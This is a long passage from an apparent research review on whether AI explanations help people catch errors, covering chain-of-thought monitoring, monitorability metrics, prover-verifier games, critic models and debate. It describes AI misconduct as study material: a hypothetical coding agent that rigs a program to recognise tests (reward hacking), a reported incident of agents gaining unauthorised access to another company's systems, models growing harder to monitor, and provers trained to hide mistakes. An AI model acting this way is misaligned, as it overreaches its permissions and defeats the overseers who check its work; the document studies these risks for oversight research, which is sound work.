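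Among the fifty participants, the plain chain of steps did best. They located 95.5 percent of the planted errors in it and wrongly reported an error in 7.7 percent of the sound solutions. With subproblems, they located 90.5 percent of the errors but raised false alarms on 20.8 percent of the sound solutions. With a plan followed by its execution, they located only 57.1 percent and raised false alarms on 19.2 percent. Yet participants most often preferred the plan, and they most often chose subproblems as the format that best supported critical evaluation.

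The plain chain's lead is less certain than the percentages suggest, because each format received at most 50 judgments, divided between sound and faulty solutions. A false-alarm rate of 7.7 percent would be 2 in 26, and 20.8 percent would be 5 in 24, so the best and worst formats may differ by only three judgments. For one of the three sets of problems, the researchers could plant errors in only two of the formats, which makes the formats harder to compare. The gap between the plain chain and the plan in locating errors is much larger and more convincing. Errors may be harder to locate with a plan because readers have to look in both the plan and its execution, and a sensible plan can make them miss an error in the execution.

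Lim and colleagues planted only errors that a reader can point to. *Critical or Compliant?* found that missing steps are harder to catch. It asked 800 people to read an AI's moral judgment of a scene and the reasoning behind it. Each person saw one example and said whether the reasoning contained an error. Labels from an existing dataset determined whether the judgment was right, and the reasoning was either sound or had a flaw that the researchers had introduced. The table shows how many people reported an error.

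| Reasoning | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People noticed every kind of flaw more often when the verdict was wrong. This is encouraging for contestability, because flaws matter most when the decision is wrong. But people also reported errors in 27 percent of the unaltered chains that came with a wrong verdict. Some of these reports may be fair, since reasoning that ends in a wrong verdict presumably contains a mistake. Others probably came from people who disliked the verdict and assumed the reasoning was bad.

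Even when the verdict was wrong, about half the readers failed to notice the missing step. The researchers also examined ordinary reasoning from six models and found that missing steps were the most common flaw. A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because it isn't on the page, and a reader may assume the writer left it out because it was obvious. The lender's letter has the same weakness because it mentions the applicant's debts without giving a figure.

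Tone made a smaller difference. Across sound and flawed reasoning combined, people reported errors 50.4 percent of the time when the reasoning used words like "might" and "perhaps", and 40.5 percent when it used words like "definitely" and "obvious". Confident wording did not make people agree with the verdict more or say they trusted the AI more. It seems only to have made them look less closely, which a survey about trust would not have shown.

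### What could explain the conflict

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how they measure success. Spitzer and colleagues report a gain in accuracy, while most of the pessimistic findings concern what happens when the AI is wrong. Step-by-step reasoning led both the radiologists and Palod and colleagues' high-school graduates to accept more right answers, but it barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. The 19 students who judged mathematics for Zhu and colleagues showed the same pattern, and their overall accuracy barely changed when they saw justifications.

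The radiologists still differed from the lay people judging moles, whom written explanations made more likely to follow a wrong prediction. Both groups could look at the image, but only the radiologists could judge whether the features the AI described fitted the disease it had named. This ability to check seems to have protected them from persuasive errors, although longer explanations did not help them find more errors than short answers did. The protection matches at least part of what Fok and Weld's thesis predicts.

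A field experiment on screening ideas, reported in an early draft of *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, fits this account. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises, and had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers decide which of 48 global health proposals should advance to the next round. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it.

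The rationale did not change how often screeners followed the AI on objective criteria, where they could look up the answer in the application, but it made them 12 percentage points more likely to follow it on subjective criteria. In the objective cases, screeners who put more effort into checking a recommendation to reject, as measured by their clicks, overruled it more often, especially when it came with a rationale. They may have found something wrong when they looked, or looked because they already had doubts.

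No one knows which proposals deserved to pass, so the experiment cannot separate right recommendations from wrong ones. Whether an increase of 12 points is good or bad depends on how well GPT-4 evaluates proposals. The experiment does show that a rationale had the most influence where people had the least information to check it against.

It also suggests that expertise protects people only when it gives them a way to check. The experts were as easily swayed as the volunteers, perhaps because knowing a field well does not help much in deciding whether a proposal is innovative enough, whereas a radiologist's training bears directly on whether a shadow is a tumour. Palod and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. Participants correctly judged 80.0 percent of the bare answers on problems they said they could solve immediately, compared with 46.7 percent on problems they said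 they could not solve.

The participants in these experiments had no private facts to check an explanation against, whereas the loan applicant knows her real debt. An explanation that didn't help them catch the AI's errors might still work very well for her.

Timing may account for some of the over-reliance. Xu and colleagues had half their participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the others saw the AI's first. Both groups went through each case twice, and by the end the order had made no difference to accuracy. But more people were deferential when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group that saw written explanations. The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of order and format, with about 19 in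 each, so this increase amounts to three or four people.

Spitzer and colleagues cite research that appears to recommend the opposite order, since doctors benefit more from a suggestion that comes before they have formed their own view. The two findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. Asking people to commit themselves first makes more sense for catching errors than for getting the most out of a reliable AI. Someone contesting a refusal has little choice of order, because the decision always comes first.

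How often the AI was wrong could also matter. Half of the answers in Palod and colleagues' study were wrong, compared with a sixth of the predictions for lay people in the skin study and a fifth of the step-by-step diagnoses in radiology. People who see a mistake half the time have more reason to become suspicious than people who rarely see one. The models behind these explanations were much weaker than current ones. If better models make fewer mistakes, people will have less practice spotting them, and the mistakes that remain may be harder to see.

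Incentives explain very little of the conflict between the studies. The high-school graduates could lose 25 cents for each wrong judgment and still accepted about half of the wrong answers. The radiologists' pay did not depend on their accuracy, yet they accepted fewer than a third of the wrong diagnoses when they saw a short answer or a step-by-step argument. Payment can make people try harder, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack. Stakes may matter more outside the laboratory, where they affect who checks at all. An applicant who was refused a loan could get it by finding the mistake, whereas finding it may only create extra work for the clerk who reviews her file.

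## Chain-of-thought monitoring as a way to catch errors

The people in these experiments each checked a handful of answers. A company that runs AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or code editor) has far more to check than its staff could read. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, companies typically have one advanced agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them.

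Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program until it passes a set of tests. The agent edits 30 files and every test passes. But in its chain of thought, it wrote that a real repair would take too long, so it would make the program recognise the tests and return the expected answers. A monitor that also has the chain of thought can find this plan in one sentence, while one that has only the edited files must work out what all the changes do.

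Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Bowen Baker and colleagues on coding agents, in which monitors detected reward hacking better with access to the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from many of the leading laboratories called such monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. It is fragile because a change in how developers train or design models could end it.

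Like the loan applicant's adviser, the monitor is a critic checking someone else's decision. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a flag from the monitor can stop the agent automatically or bring in a human reviewer. A flag therefore works like evidence that meets the triggering standard. Unlike the applicant, the monitor is usually run by the company whose system it checks, and that company has to switch it on. *Suspicious Minds* (Cullen O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents worked together for several days in 2026 to gain unauthorised access to the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught this if it had been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

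### Monitorability without faithfulness

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from a model's chain of thought and outputs. It differs from faithfulness because a monitor needs only the part of the reasoning that reveals the behaviour. The coding agent's trace would be unfaithful if it omitted how the agent chose which files to edit and gave a false reason for one of the edits, but a monitor could still catch the cheating from the sentence about recognising the tests. Another trace could describe 40 steps accurately and leave out the one improper hint that determined the answer. It would do well on most tests of faithfulness but be useless to a monitor looking for hints.

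Monitorability is also easier to test, because researchers don't need a proxy for the model's hidden computation. They can check whether the agent rigged the program and count how often the monitor was right.

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found some evidence that monitorability can change separately from how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning text. They trained two small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers and correct formatting. Monitorability often rose early in training, though how much depended on the training data, but the answers did not become more dependent on the reasoning text. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to less varied responses and to the models drawing more on the prompt, which contained the hints.

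The two properties are still connected. If the text had nothing to do with what the model was doing, a monitor could catch misconduct only by luck. People usually expect a connection because some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its working, so the working has to appear in the trace, including any that a dangerous action requires. This argument gives little reason to expect a connection for tasks the model can do without writing anything, or for small influences on an easy choice.

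### Scoring legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give each chain of thought two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who gave the task could follow the text unaided, in the language of the request. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer. An AI model assigns the scores using a written rubric, which includes examples for a question about the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4.

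| Chain of thought | Answer | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete working, but in German | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Only the last step, √25 = 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| All the arithmetic, without naming Pythagoras' theorem | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| A reverie in which the numbers appear as clouds | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Complete working, then a switch to an invented "Newton's law of triangles" | 5 | 4 | 4 |
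| The same text as in the row above | 6 | not scored | not scored |

To check the scorer, Emmons and colleagues damaged good chains of thought on purpose. When they encoded the text or rewrote it in a made-up language, legibility fell to between 0 and 50 percent of the maximum. When they removed reasoning steps, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed legible.

Emmons and colleagues then scored five models on hard problems, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Average legibility ranged from 97.3 to 99.9 percent of the maximum, and average coverage from 95.3 to 99.4 percent. The lapses in coverage included final answers that the reasoning never mentioned. These scores are too close to the maximum to rank the models well. The measure is more useful for detecting whether a later model stops writing readable reasoning, which is what they designed it to do.

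They score only right answers, because a struggling model tends to write confused text, and including it would make the score reflect ability as well as transparency. That makes sense for a measure meant to warn of unreadable reasoning. But someone contesting a decision needs to know about the chains of thought behind wrong answers. The measure leaves out the case she would care about most, the last row of the table, where the answer of 6 is wrong and the text contains an invented law that any critic could quote.

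A high score also doesn't mean that the reasoning is good. A confused argument gets full marks for legibility if a reader can follow it. On multiple-choice questions, a model that openly says it guessed gets full marks for coverage, which is fair because the admission gives readers an excellent reason to challenge the answer.

### Counting what a monitor detects

In 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues introduced a more direct approach, which measures how often a monitor detects what it is meant to detect. Fu and colleagues describe three kinds of test. In an intervention test, the experimenter adds something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the addition influenced the model. In a process test, the model has solved a problem correctly and the monitor has to find evidence of a valid route to the solution. In an outcome-property test, the experimenter independently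 labels the model's behaviour, for instance as reward hacking, and the monitor has to detect that behaviour.

Intervention tests need a correction, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Let p₁ be how often the model gives that answer with the hint and p₀ how often it does so without. The share of hinted answers that the hint must account for is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Guan and colleagues take the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags and divide it by R, with a maximum of 1:

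sensitivity = min(1, share flagged / R)

They then multiply by a term for false alarms:

g-mean² = sensitivity × √(specificity with the hint × specificity without it)

Specificity is how often the monitor does not flag the response, measured with the hint when the model saw it but gave another answer, and without the hint when there was none.

Suppose a hint suggests that the answer to a question is C. The model answers C in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 50 of 100 runs with it. The hint is therefore responsible for at least 30 of those 50 answers, and R is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. If the monitor flags 24 of the 50, or 48 percent, its sensitivity is 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8. If the two specificities are 0.81 and 1, their geometric mean is 0.9 and the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

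That sensitivity is the best case. It assumes that all 24 flags were on answers the hint caused, which would mean that the monitor caught 24 of 30. But 20 of the flags could have been on the 20 answers that the model might have given anyway, leaving only 4 of 30, or 13 percent. Fu and colleagues prove that the true detection rate lies between

max(0, (share flagged + R − 1) / R) and min(1, share flagged / R)

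and that more data may not narrow the range. Guan and colleagues published equivalent limits in October 2026. The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. For one small model and one type of task, Fu and colleagues report that training raised a slightly simplified version of the score by 12.45 points with the upper limit and lowered it by 6.22 points with the lower one. If the model never gives the hinted answer on its own, the two limits meet, so an experimenter can avoid most of the problem by hinting at answers the model would hardly ever choose.

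Selection can also distort the score, because experimenters usually keep only the questions on which the hint changed the model's behaviour, and some of those changes will have happened by chance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the measure to a new model called Beam, therefore uses one set of responses to choose questions and another to calculate the score. On process tests, Beam did as well as an open-weight model of similar size.

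Xiong and colleagues used a simpler score, sensitivity multiplied by specificity. The best average they report for any training mixture was 0.639 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.566 for one with 1.5 billion. The score correlated weakly and inconsistently with the models' capability, and it was lower on harder questions. These models are far smaller than the ones companies use as agents, so the figures are more informative about the measure than about current practice. Unlike the legibility scores, they leave plenty of room for a model to get better or worse.

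A monitor with a good score can still waste much of its reviewers' time. Suppose 10 of 10,000 runs involve misconduct, and a monitor catches 80 percent of those and clears 98 percent of the rest. Its score on the simpler measure would be 0.784. It would catch 8 of the 10 bad runs but also flag about 200 runs without misconduct, so only 4 percent of its flags would be justified. Reviewers would need to see quickly what each flag was about.

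### What developers could report

Davies and Bearman want developers to publish figures on monitorability with every major model. They treat monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose something to report for each. They chose these proposals from 21 candidates, which they scored on how informative and practical each would be.

| Condition | What developers would report or provide |
|---|---|
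| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks | Raw chains of thought and relevant details of the model's design, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | Average legibility, from 0 to 4 |
| It matches what the model computed | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Share of harmful behaviours that the monitor misses |
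| The chain of thought adds something | Detection from actions alone, from the chain of thought alone, and from both |

Davies and Bearman call detection the "bottom-line lagging indicator". Every condition above it in the table could hold and the monitor could still miss the misconduct, perhaps because it was too weak or accepted a bad argument. Detection is the purpose of monitoring, so good results on the other measures cannot make up for failing at it. It is a lagging indicator because a poor detection figure appears only after something earlier has gone wrong. The other figures may help locate the cause.

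Their detection indicator counts only missed behaviours, so a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect figure. Developers should publish the false-alarm rate alongside this figure, as Guan and colleagues' score already requires. The figure also depends on which harmful behaviours the developer tests, and there is no standard set yet.

Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three fully reported how much the chain of thought adds to detection but only partly reported the other four items. The companies define and test these items differently, so readers cannot compare their results.

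The reports that developers do publish have become less reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its previous models. It also said that Astra could do many more tasks without any chain of thought. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, even though its chain of thought remained legible.

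OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, tracks how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning and how far it can control what its reasoning text shows. Models that had learned to predict ordinary text better in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning text. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects further evidence on pretraining, asks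 all leading developers to publish the same comparison.

If better pretraining is part of the cause, preserving monitorability would require developers to give up some of what makes their models better. Drawing on the UK institute's own testing, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

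### How far monitoring resembles contesting

Suppose the lender in the loan example replaces its formula with a language model. The chain of thought for the applicant reads roughly as follows: she earns 30 and owes 12, so her debt is 40 percent of her income; this is too high for someone with 2 years in her job, so the lender should refuse her. The lender then tells her by letter that her debts are too high for what she earns.

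A monitor reading this chain of thought would find nothing wrong. The model followed its instructions, considered nothing improper and got the percentage right, and the 12 matches the credit record. The applicant would immediately recognise the 12 as a ground for contesting the decision, but she gets only the letter, not the chain of thought.

Monitors mostly look for misconduct, which is part of the difficulty. OpenAI, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, describes Astra's lower monitorability as less "incriminating information" about misbehaviour in its chain of thought. But a false debt figure may be a typing error that incriminates nobody, and the applicant doesn't have to show that anyone behaved badly to have the refusal reversed. UK AISI says a monitor should detect plain mistakes too, but the tests described above hardly cover them. Legibility, coverage and process tests use right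 answers, and intervention tests check whether something influenced the model, not whether the answer was wrong. Outcome-property tests could cover innocent mistakes if researchers labelled answers as right or wrong, much as Zhu and colleagues did for the justifications that users see.

Another difference from an explanation is that the model did not write the chain of thought for the person reading it. Emmons and colleagues deliberately did not ask for an explanation, since they wanted to see what models write when they need to reason. This helps a critic because a lender can choose among dozens of true counterfactuals, while a trace written before the decision has not gone through that selection. But nobody has picked out the important parts of the trace either, so the applicant might have to read several pages to find the debt figure. She would also not learn that a debt of 10 would have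 got her the loan. If lenders had to show traces to applicants, they would also have a reason to train models to write more presentable ones, which could make the traces less informative.

For now, most decision subjects would see at best a summary. Developers have reasons to withhold raw traces, which competitors could use to train their own models and which sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified third parties such as governments, accredited researchers and independent verification organisations, a group that does not include loan applicants. Legibility, as Emmons and colleagues define it, assumes that the first person to read the trace will be the one who gave the model its task, which in lending is someone at the lender. A trace could therefore be rated fully legible to a loan officer and still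 be of no use to the applicant.

A summary can be accurate and still omit an important detail, as when 12 becomes "too high" in the lender's letter. The visible answer may omit it too. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, models mentioned a misleading hint far less often in the answer than in the thinking text. A high monitorability score for the raw trace therefore doesn't show that a person with only the summary could catch any errors.

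Monitors and contesters also produce different things. In Guan and colleagues' formula, the monitor outputs a yes or a no. That can start a review, but it doesn't give a ground that someone else can examine. Two reviewers who receive the same flag may look for different problems, and if neither finds one, they can't tell whether the monitor made a mistake or they did. An applicant who writes that she owes 7 and encloses a bank statement tells the clerk what to check and how.

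### What each practice could borrow

Monitors could be designed to give the grounds for each flag. In the coding example, a useful flag would include the sentence about recognising the tests, the instruction that the agent broke, and the line of code that breaks it. The reviewer could then check the code without relying on the trace, which might misdescribe what the agent did. The quoted sentence would justify an investigation, but a finding of cheating would have to be based on the code. Researchers could score monitors on how many of their grounds an independent reviewer upholds, as Marro and colleagues did with critiques of mathematical answers, though this would take more time than counting correct flags.

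It would also help to set one standard of evidence for triggering a review and a stricter one for overturning the result. A company might reasonably pause an agent on a weak suspicion, because a pause does little harm. Before retraining the model or announcing that it cheated, the company should want evidence that holds up even if the chain of thought is wrong.

People who design ways to contest decisions could borrow two practices from chain-of-thought monitoring. One is checking decisions before anyone complains, because most wrongly refused applicants may never write to the lender, particularly if the letter gives them no reason to. The other is comparing different kinds of access. A lender could test how many planted errors critics find with the decision alone, with the explanation, with the raw trace, and with the trace and the applicant's papers together. Applicants would lose little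 by not seeing the trace if it added nothing to the explanation, but if it added a lot, the lender would struggle to defend its explanation.

Applicants might also be able to contest refusals when access to the raw trace is restricted. An ombudsman or an accredited adviser could read the trace on the applicant's behalf without publishing it, as Davies and Bearman's qualified outsiders would. An AI monitor could do the same for every refusal if it had the applicant's bank statement as well as the lender's record. It could then quote the 12 in one document and the 7 in the other. But somebody would first have to ask the applicant for her bank statement, and Huang and Grote's remedy of asking her to confirm the record would be simpler.

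## Designing and training systems so that their explanations expose errors

Most explanations tested so far came from models that nobody had trained to reveal mistakes. Developers could train models to do this directly by having them explain their answers to a critic and basing the reward on how the critic responds. The result depends heavily on the reward they choose.

### Acceptance or accuracy

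Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a critic accepts or rejects each answer after reading the explanation. Developers could give the model a point for every answer the critic accepts, or for every right answer the critic accepts and every wrong answer the critic rejects.

| What the explanations do | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Points for acceptance | Points for accuracy |
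|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose some errors | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 | 88 |
| Persuade perfectly | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Expose every error | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 100 |

A model that always persuades the critic to accept gets every point for acceptance, but the critic is right only 80 percent of the time, the same as if she had accepted everything without reading it. If a model that exposes some errors learned to persuade her every time, it would gain 16 points for acceptance, and she would miss 12 more errors.

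If developers reward a model only for how accurately a critic judges its answers, the model could earn every point by giving 100 absurd answers that the critic rejects. Developers therefore have to reward right answers too. A model that detects an error in its answer will then usually earn more by correcting it than by pointing it out, so most of the errors that survive training will be ones the model doesn't detect. It can't point these out, but it can learn habits that make them easier for others to find, such as stating the figures it used and doing one calculation per step. A lender's model, for example, can state the debt of 12 in its letter without detecting that the figure is false.

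### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to teach such habits in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They built on a game that Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems and shows its working. A much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is right. The verifier stands in for a person less capable than the prover.

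The game has two goals. If v(x, z) is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, for a solution z to a problem x, they are:

- completeness: for every x, the helpful prover's solution z is right and v(x, z) = 1
- soundness: for every x and every wrong solution z that a similar prover could write, v(x, z) = 0

Real models can only approximate these, and training them takes several rounds. In each round, the verifier first learns from equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The prover then practises writing solutions that the verifier will accept, trying to produce right ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. For the next round, the researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and reset both models to their original state.

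The prover's reward depends on how the verifier scores several solutions to the same problem. Suppose four solutions written in the helpful role score 3, 1, −2 and −2 relative to their average. The top solution earns 3 if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, and the next one likewise earns or loses 1. The other two lose 1 each, even if they are right. A right answer therefore earns points only if the verifier finds its working more convincing than average. In the sneaky role, the prover earns points for wrong solutions instead.

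For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get right answers. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its text became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution judged its work more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before the training. When the prover was trained with the game instead, people's speed and accuracy improved from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from before the training, although the prover now solved substantially more problems.

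The game therefore kept the explanations checkable while the model improved, but did not make them easier to check than they were at the start. The evidence for this is fairly strong, since 75 participants made nearly 16,000 judgments. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so someone who accepted every solution would have been right only about half the time. But average accuracy across both kinds doesn't show whether people caught more wrong solutions or accepted more right ones.

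The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one late example, two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution's steps are sensible except that it miscalculates the division as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons when three would do. In a pilot study, ten people became worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. The same network plays both roles, so a developer who trains a model this way also gets a model that can write well-hidden mistakes on request.

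Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for acceptance, as measured by the verifier's score. Unlike the prover in the example above, which kept its 80 right answers, theirs became less accurate, and the researchers stopped each round once its accuracy had fallen below 20 percent. Over several rounds the verifiers generally became harder to fool, but the pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

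The method needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tried it on only one set of them. It also depends on the verifier's size. Verifiers with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one with a ten-thousandth led to weak provers whose text was hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and people also found its prover's solutions hard to judge.

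### Separating the working from the explanation

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the original game lowered the share of problems solved by 20 percentage points, from 80 percent for the prover trained only for right answers to 60 percent for the game's prover. Kirchner and colleagues had suspected that a single text could not serve well as both the model's working and the reader's explanation. They suggested leaving the working unchanged and training a second model to rewrite it in a readable form.

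Kim and Lee trained a solver to get right answers, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator received the correct answer so that it could avoid it, and wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues had already rewritten justifications without changing the answers, but they did not train a model against a verifier.

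| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The separation barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less fair than it looks, because the prover in that game had no chance to work privately before writing its explanation. Kim and Lee say this may be a main cause of its poor result. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 and did not test the explanations on people, although the translations became shorter and more structured.

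Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8 percent of the time. This is much weaker than faithfulness in the usual sense, because the translation may have nothing in common with how the solver reached its answer. That matters less to a critic in mathematics, where any complete argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake. A refusal letter can explain a wrong decision without any mistake in its reasoning, because the record it accurately describes may be false.

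A translator can help critics most when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43 percent of the test problems. The translation should then make the mistake easy to see, but Kim and Lee's reward discourages this. If the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that the verifier rates as more convincing than average loses points equal to its margin, measured in standard deviations. One that is less convincing than average loses 2 points. With four translations per problem, the margin cannot exceed about 1.7, so the translator loses least by being slightly more convincing than average and most by making the error obvious. Developers could reverse the reward for wrong answers, but the translator would still have no information about which answers were wrong. It would have to learn a way of writing that makes right answers more convincing and wrong ones less so.

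### Critic models

Another approach is to leave the explanation as it is and train a better critic. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this to real requests for computer code with a model called CriticGPT.

CriticGPT's developers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so that the location of each error was known. The programmers described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The programmers then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating whether each one found the inserted bug, missed anything serious, invented problems or complained about trivial ones. The developers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well. Rewarding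 critiques this way is closer to contestability than rewarding yes-or-no verdicts, because a critic has to describe the actual fault to score well.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But it also invented bugs, and longer critiques contained more real bugs and more false ones. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's drafts, they caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, largely by deleting comments.

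A false objection costs more in a busy company than in an experiment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI critic that can search the whole codebase and run programs. They want it to make only comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where P is a probability and C a benefit or cost. Suppose that catching a bug saves 120 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 30 percent chance of being correct is worth 36 − 10 − 14 = 12 minutes. At 20 percent it is worth 24 − 10 − 16 = −2 minutes, so the critic should keep quiet. The threshold depends on what is at stake, and for someone wrongly refused a loan, even a doubtful objection may be worth raising.

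Programmers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the critic's comments. This suggests that many comments were useful, although a programmer may accept a suggestion because it is easy, and the figure doesn't account for bugs the critic missed. Trębacz and colleagues worry that programmers will treat a review without comments as a guarantee. When they reduced the amount of reasoning the critic could do, it found known problems less reliably in code written by Codex, which is the same underlying model in another role, than in code written by people. A critic may be least useful where it tends to miss the same errors as the model it checks.

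OpenAI uses a different, more sensitive checker during training, when false alarms matter less. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker during and after training. A model trained to satisfy the checker's criteria may pick up habits, such as excessive caution, that annoy the people who later read its work.

More recent work has looked for ways to reward good objections without paying people to plant errors. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes that precise rewards are harder to get for critiques than for answers. It proposes giving a model the critique, having it revise the original answer several times, and counting how many revisions are correct. A strong model might correct the answer without the critique, so it would be fairer to count only the improvement over revisions made without it.

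*ReCrit* (2026) rewards a model according to whether its answer is right before and after criticism. Correcting a wrong answer earns the largest reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one brings the largest penalty. The model gets a small reward for keeping a right answer and a small penalty for keeping a wrong one. Like Zhu and colleagues' balanced score, this prevents a critic from doing well by objecting to everything.

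*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) tests whether a critic has located the mistake in a failed solution. The original model solves the problem again from just before the flagged step and from just after it, four times each. If the critic flagged the real mistake, starting before it should work better. It did, and the difference was 45 percent larger for the newly trained critic than for a comparison critic of the same size. That advantage was only 1.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.1. The new critic was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, it rated the right answer higher 78 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the other critic.

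### Debate

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Each debater is rewarded only for persuading the judge, which worked badly on its own, but here the opponent has an incentive to expose false claims. If the judge can recognise a good refutation, a debater with a bad case can no longer win just by sounding convincing.

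Early results on debate were mixed, according to the review in Kirchner and colleagues' paper. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debate did not make people more accurate when they had little time. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped human judges more than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained only to be persuasive helped both people and weaker models reach the right answer in debates. Unlike prover-verifier games, that training does not require anyone to know the right answers.

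Most of these experiments used questions about short stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The debaters could support their claims with quotations, and software could confirm that the quotations were genuine, so false claims were fairly easy to expose. In mathematics, the judge can see everything the debaters see but may still be unable to follow it. In the refused loan example, neither debater would know that the debt of 12 was false.

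The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues showed to high-school graduates resemble debate, but one model wrote both sides, and nobody rewarded it for refuting its own arguments. Debate gives each side a reason to find the other's errors, but the judge still has to verify them. Some judges in Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiments with AI critics tended not to do so.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using this family of methods, known as scalable oversight, in production. OpenAI's code reviewer seems to be at least a partial exception, since it grew out of the work on CriticGPT. Debate has no comparable use yet.

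### Training explanations to predict the model

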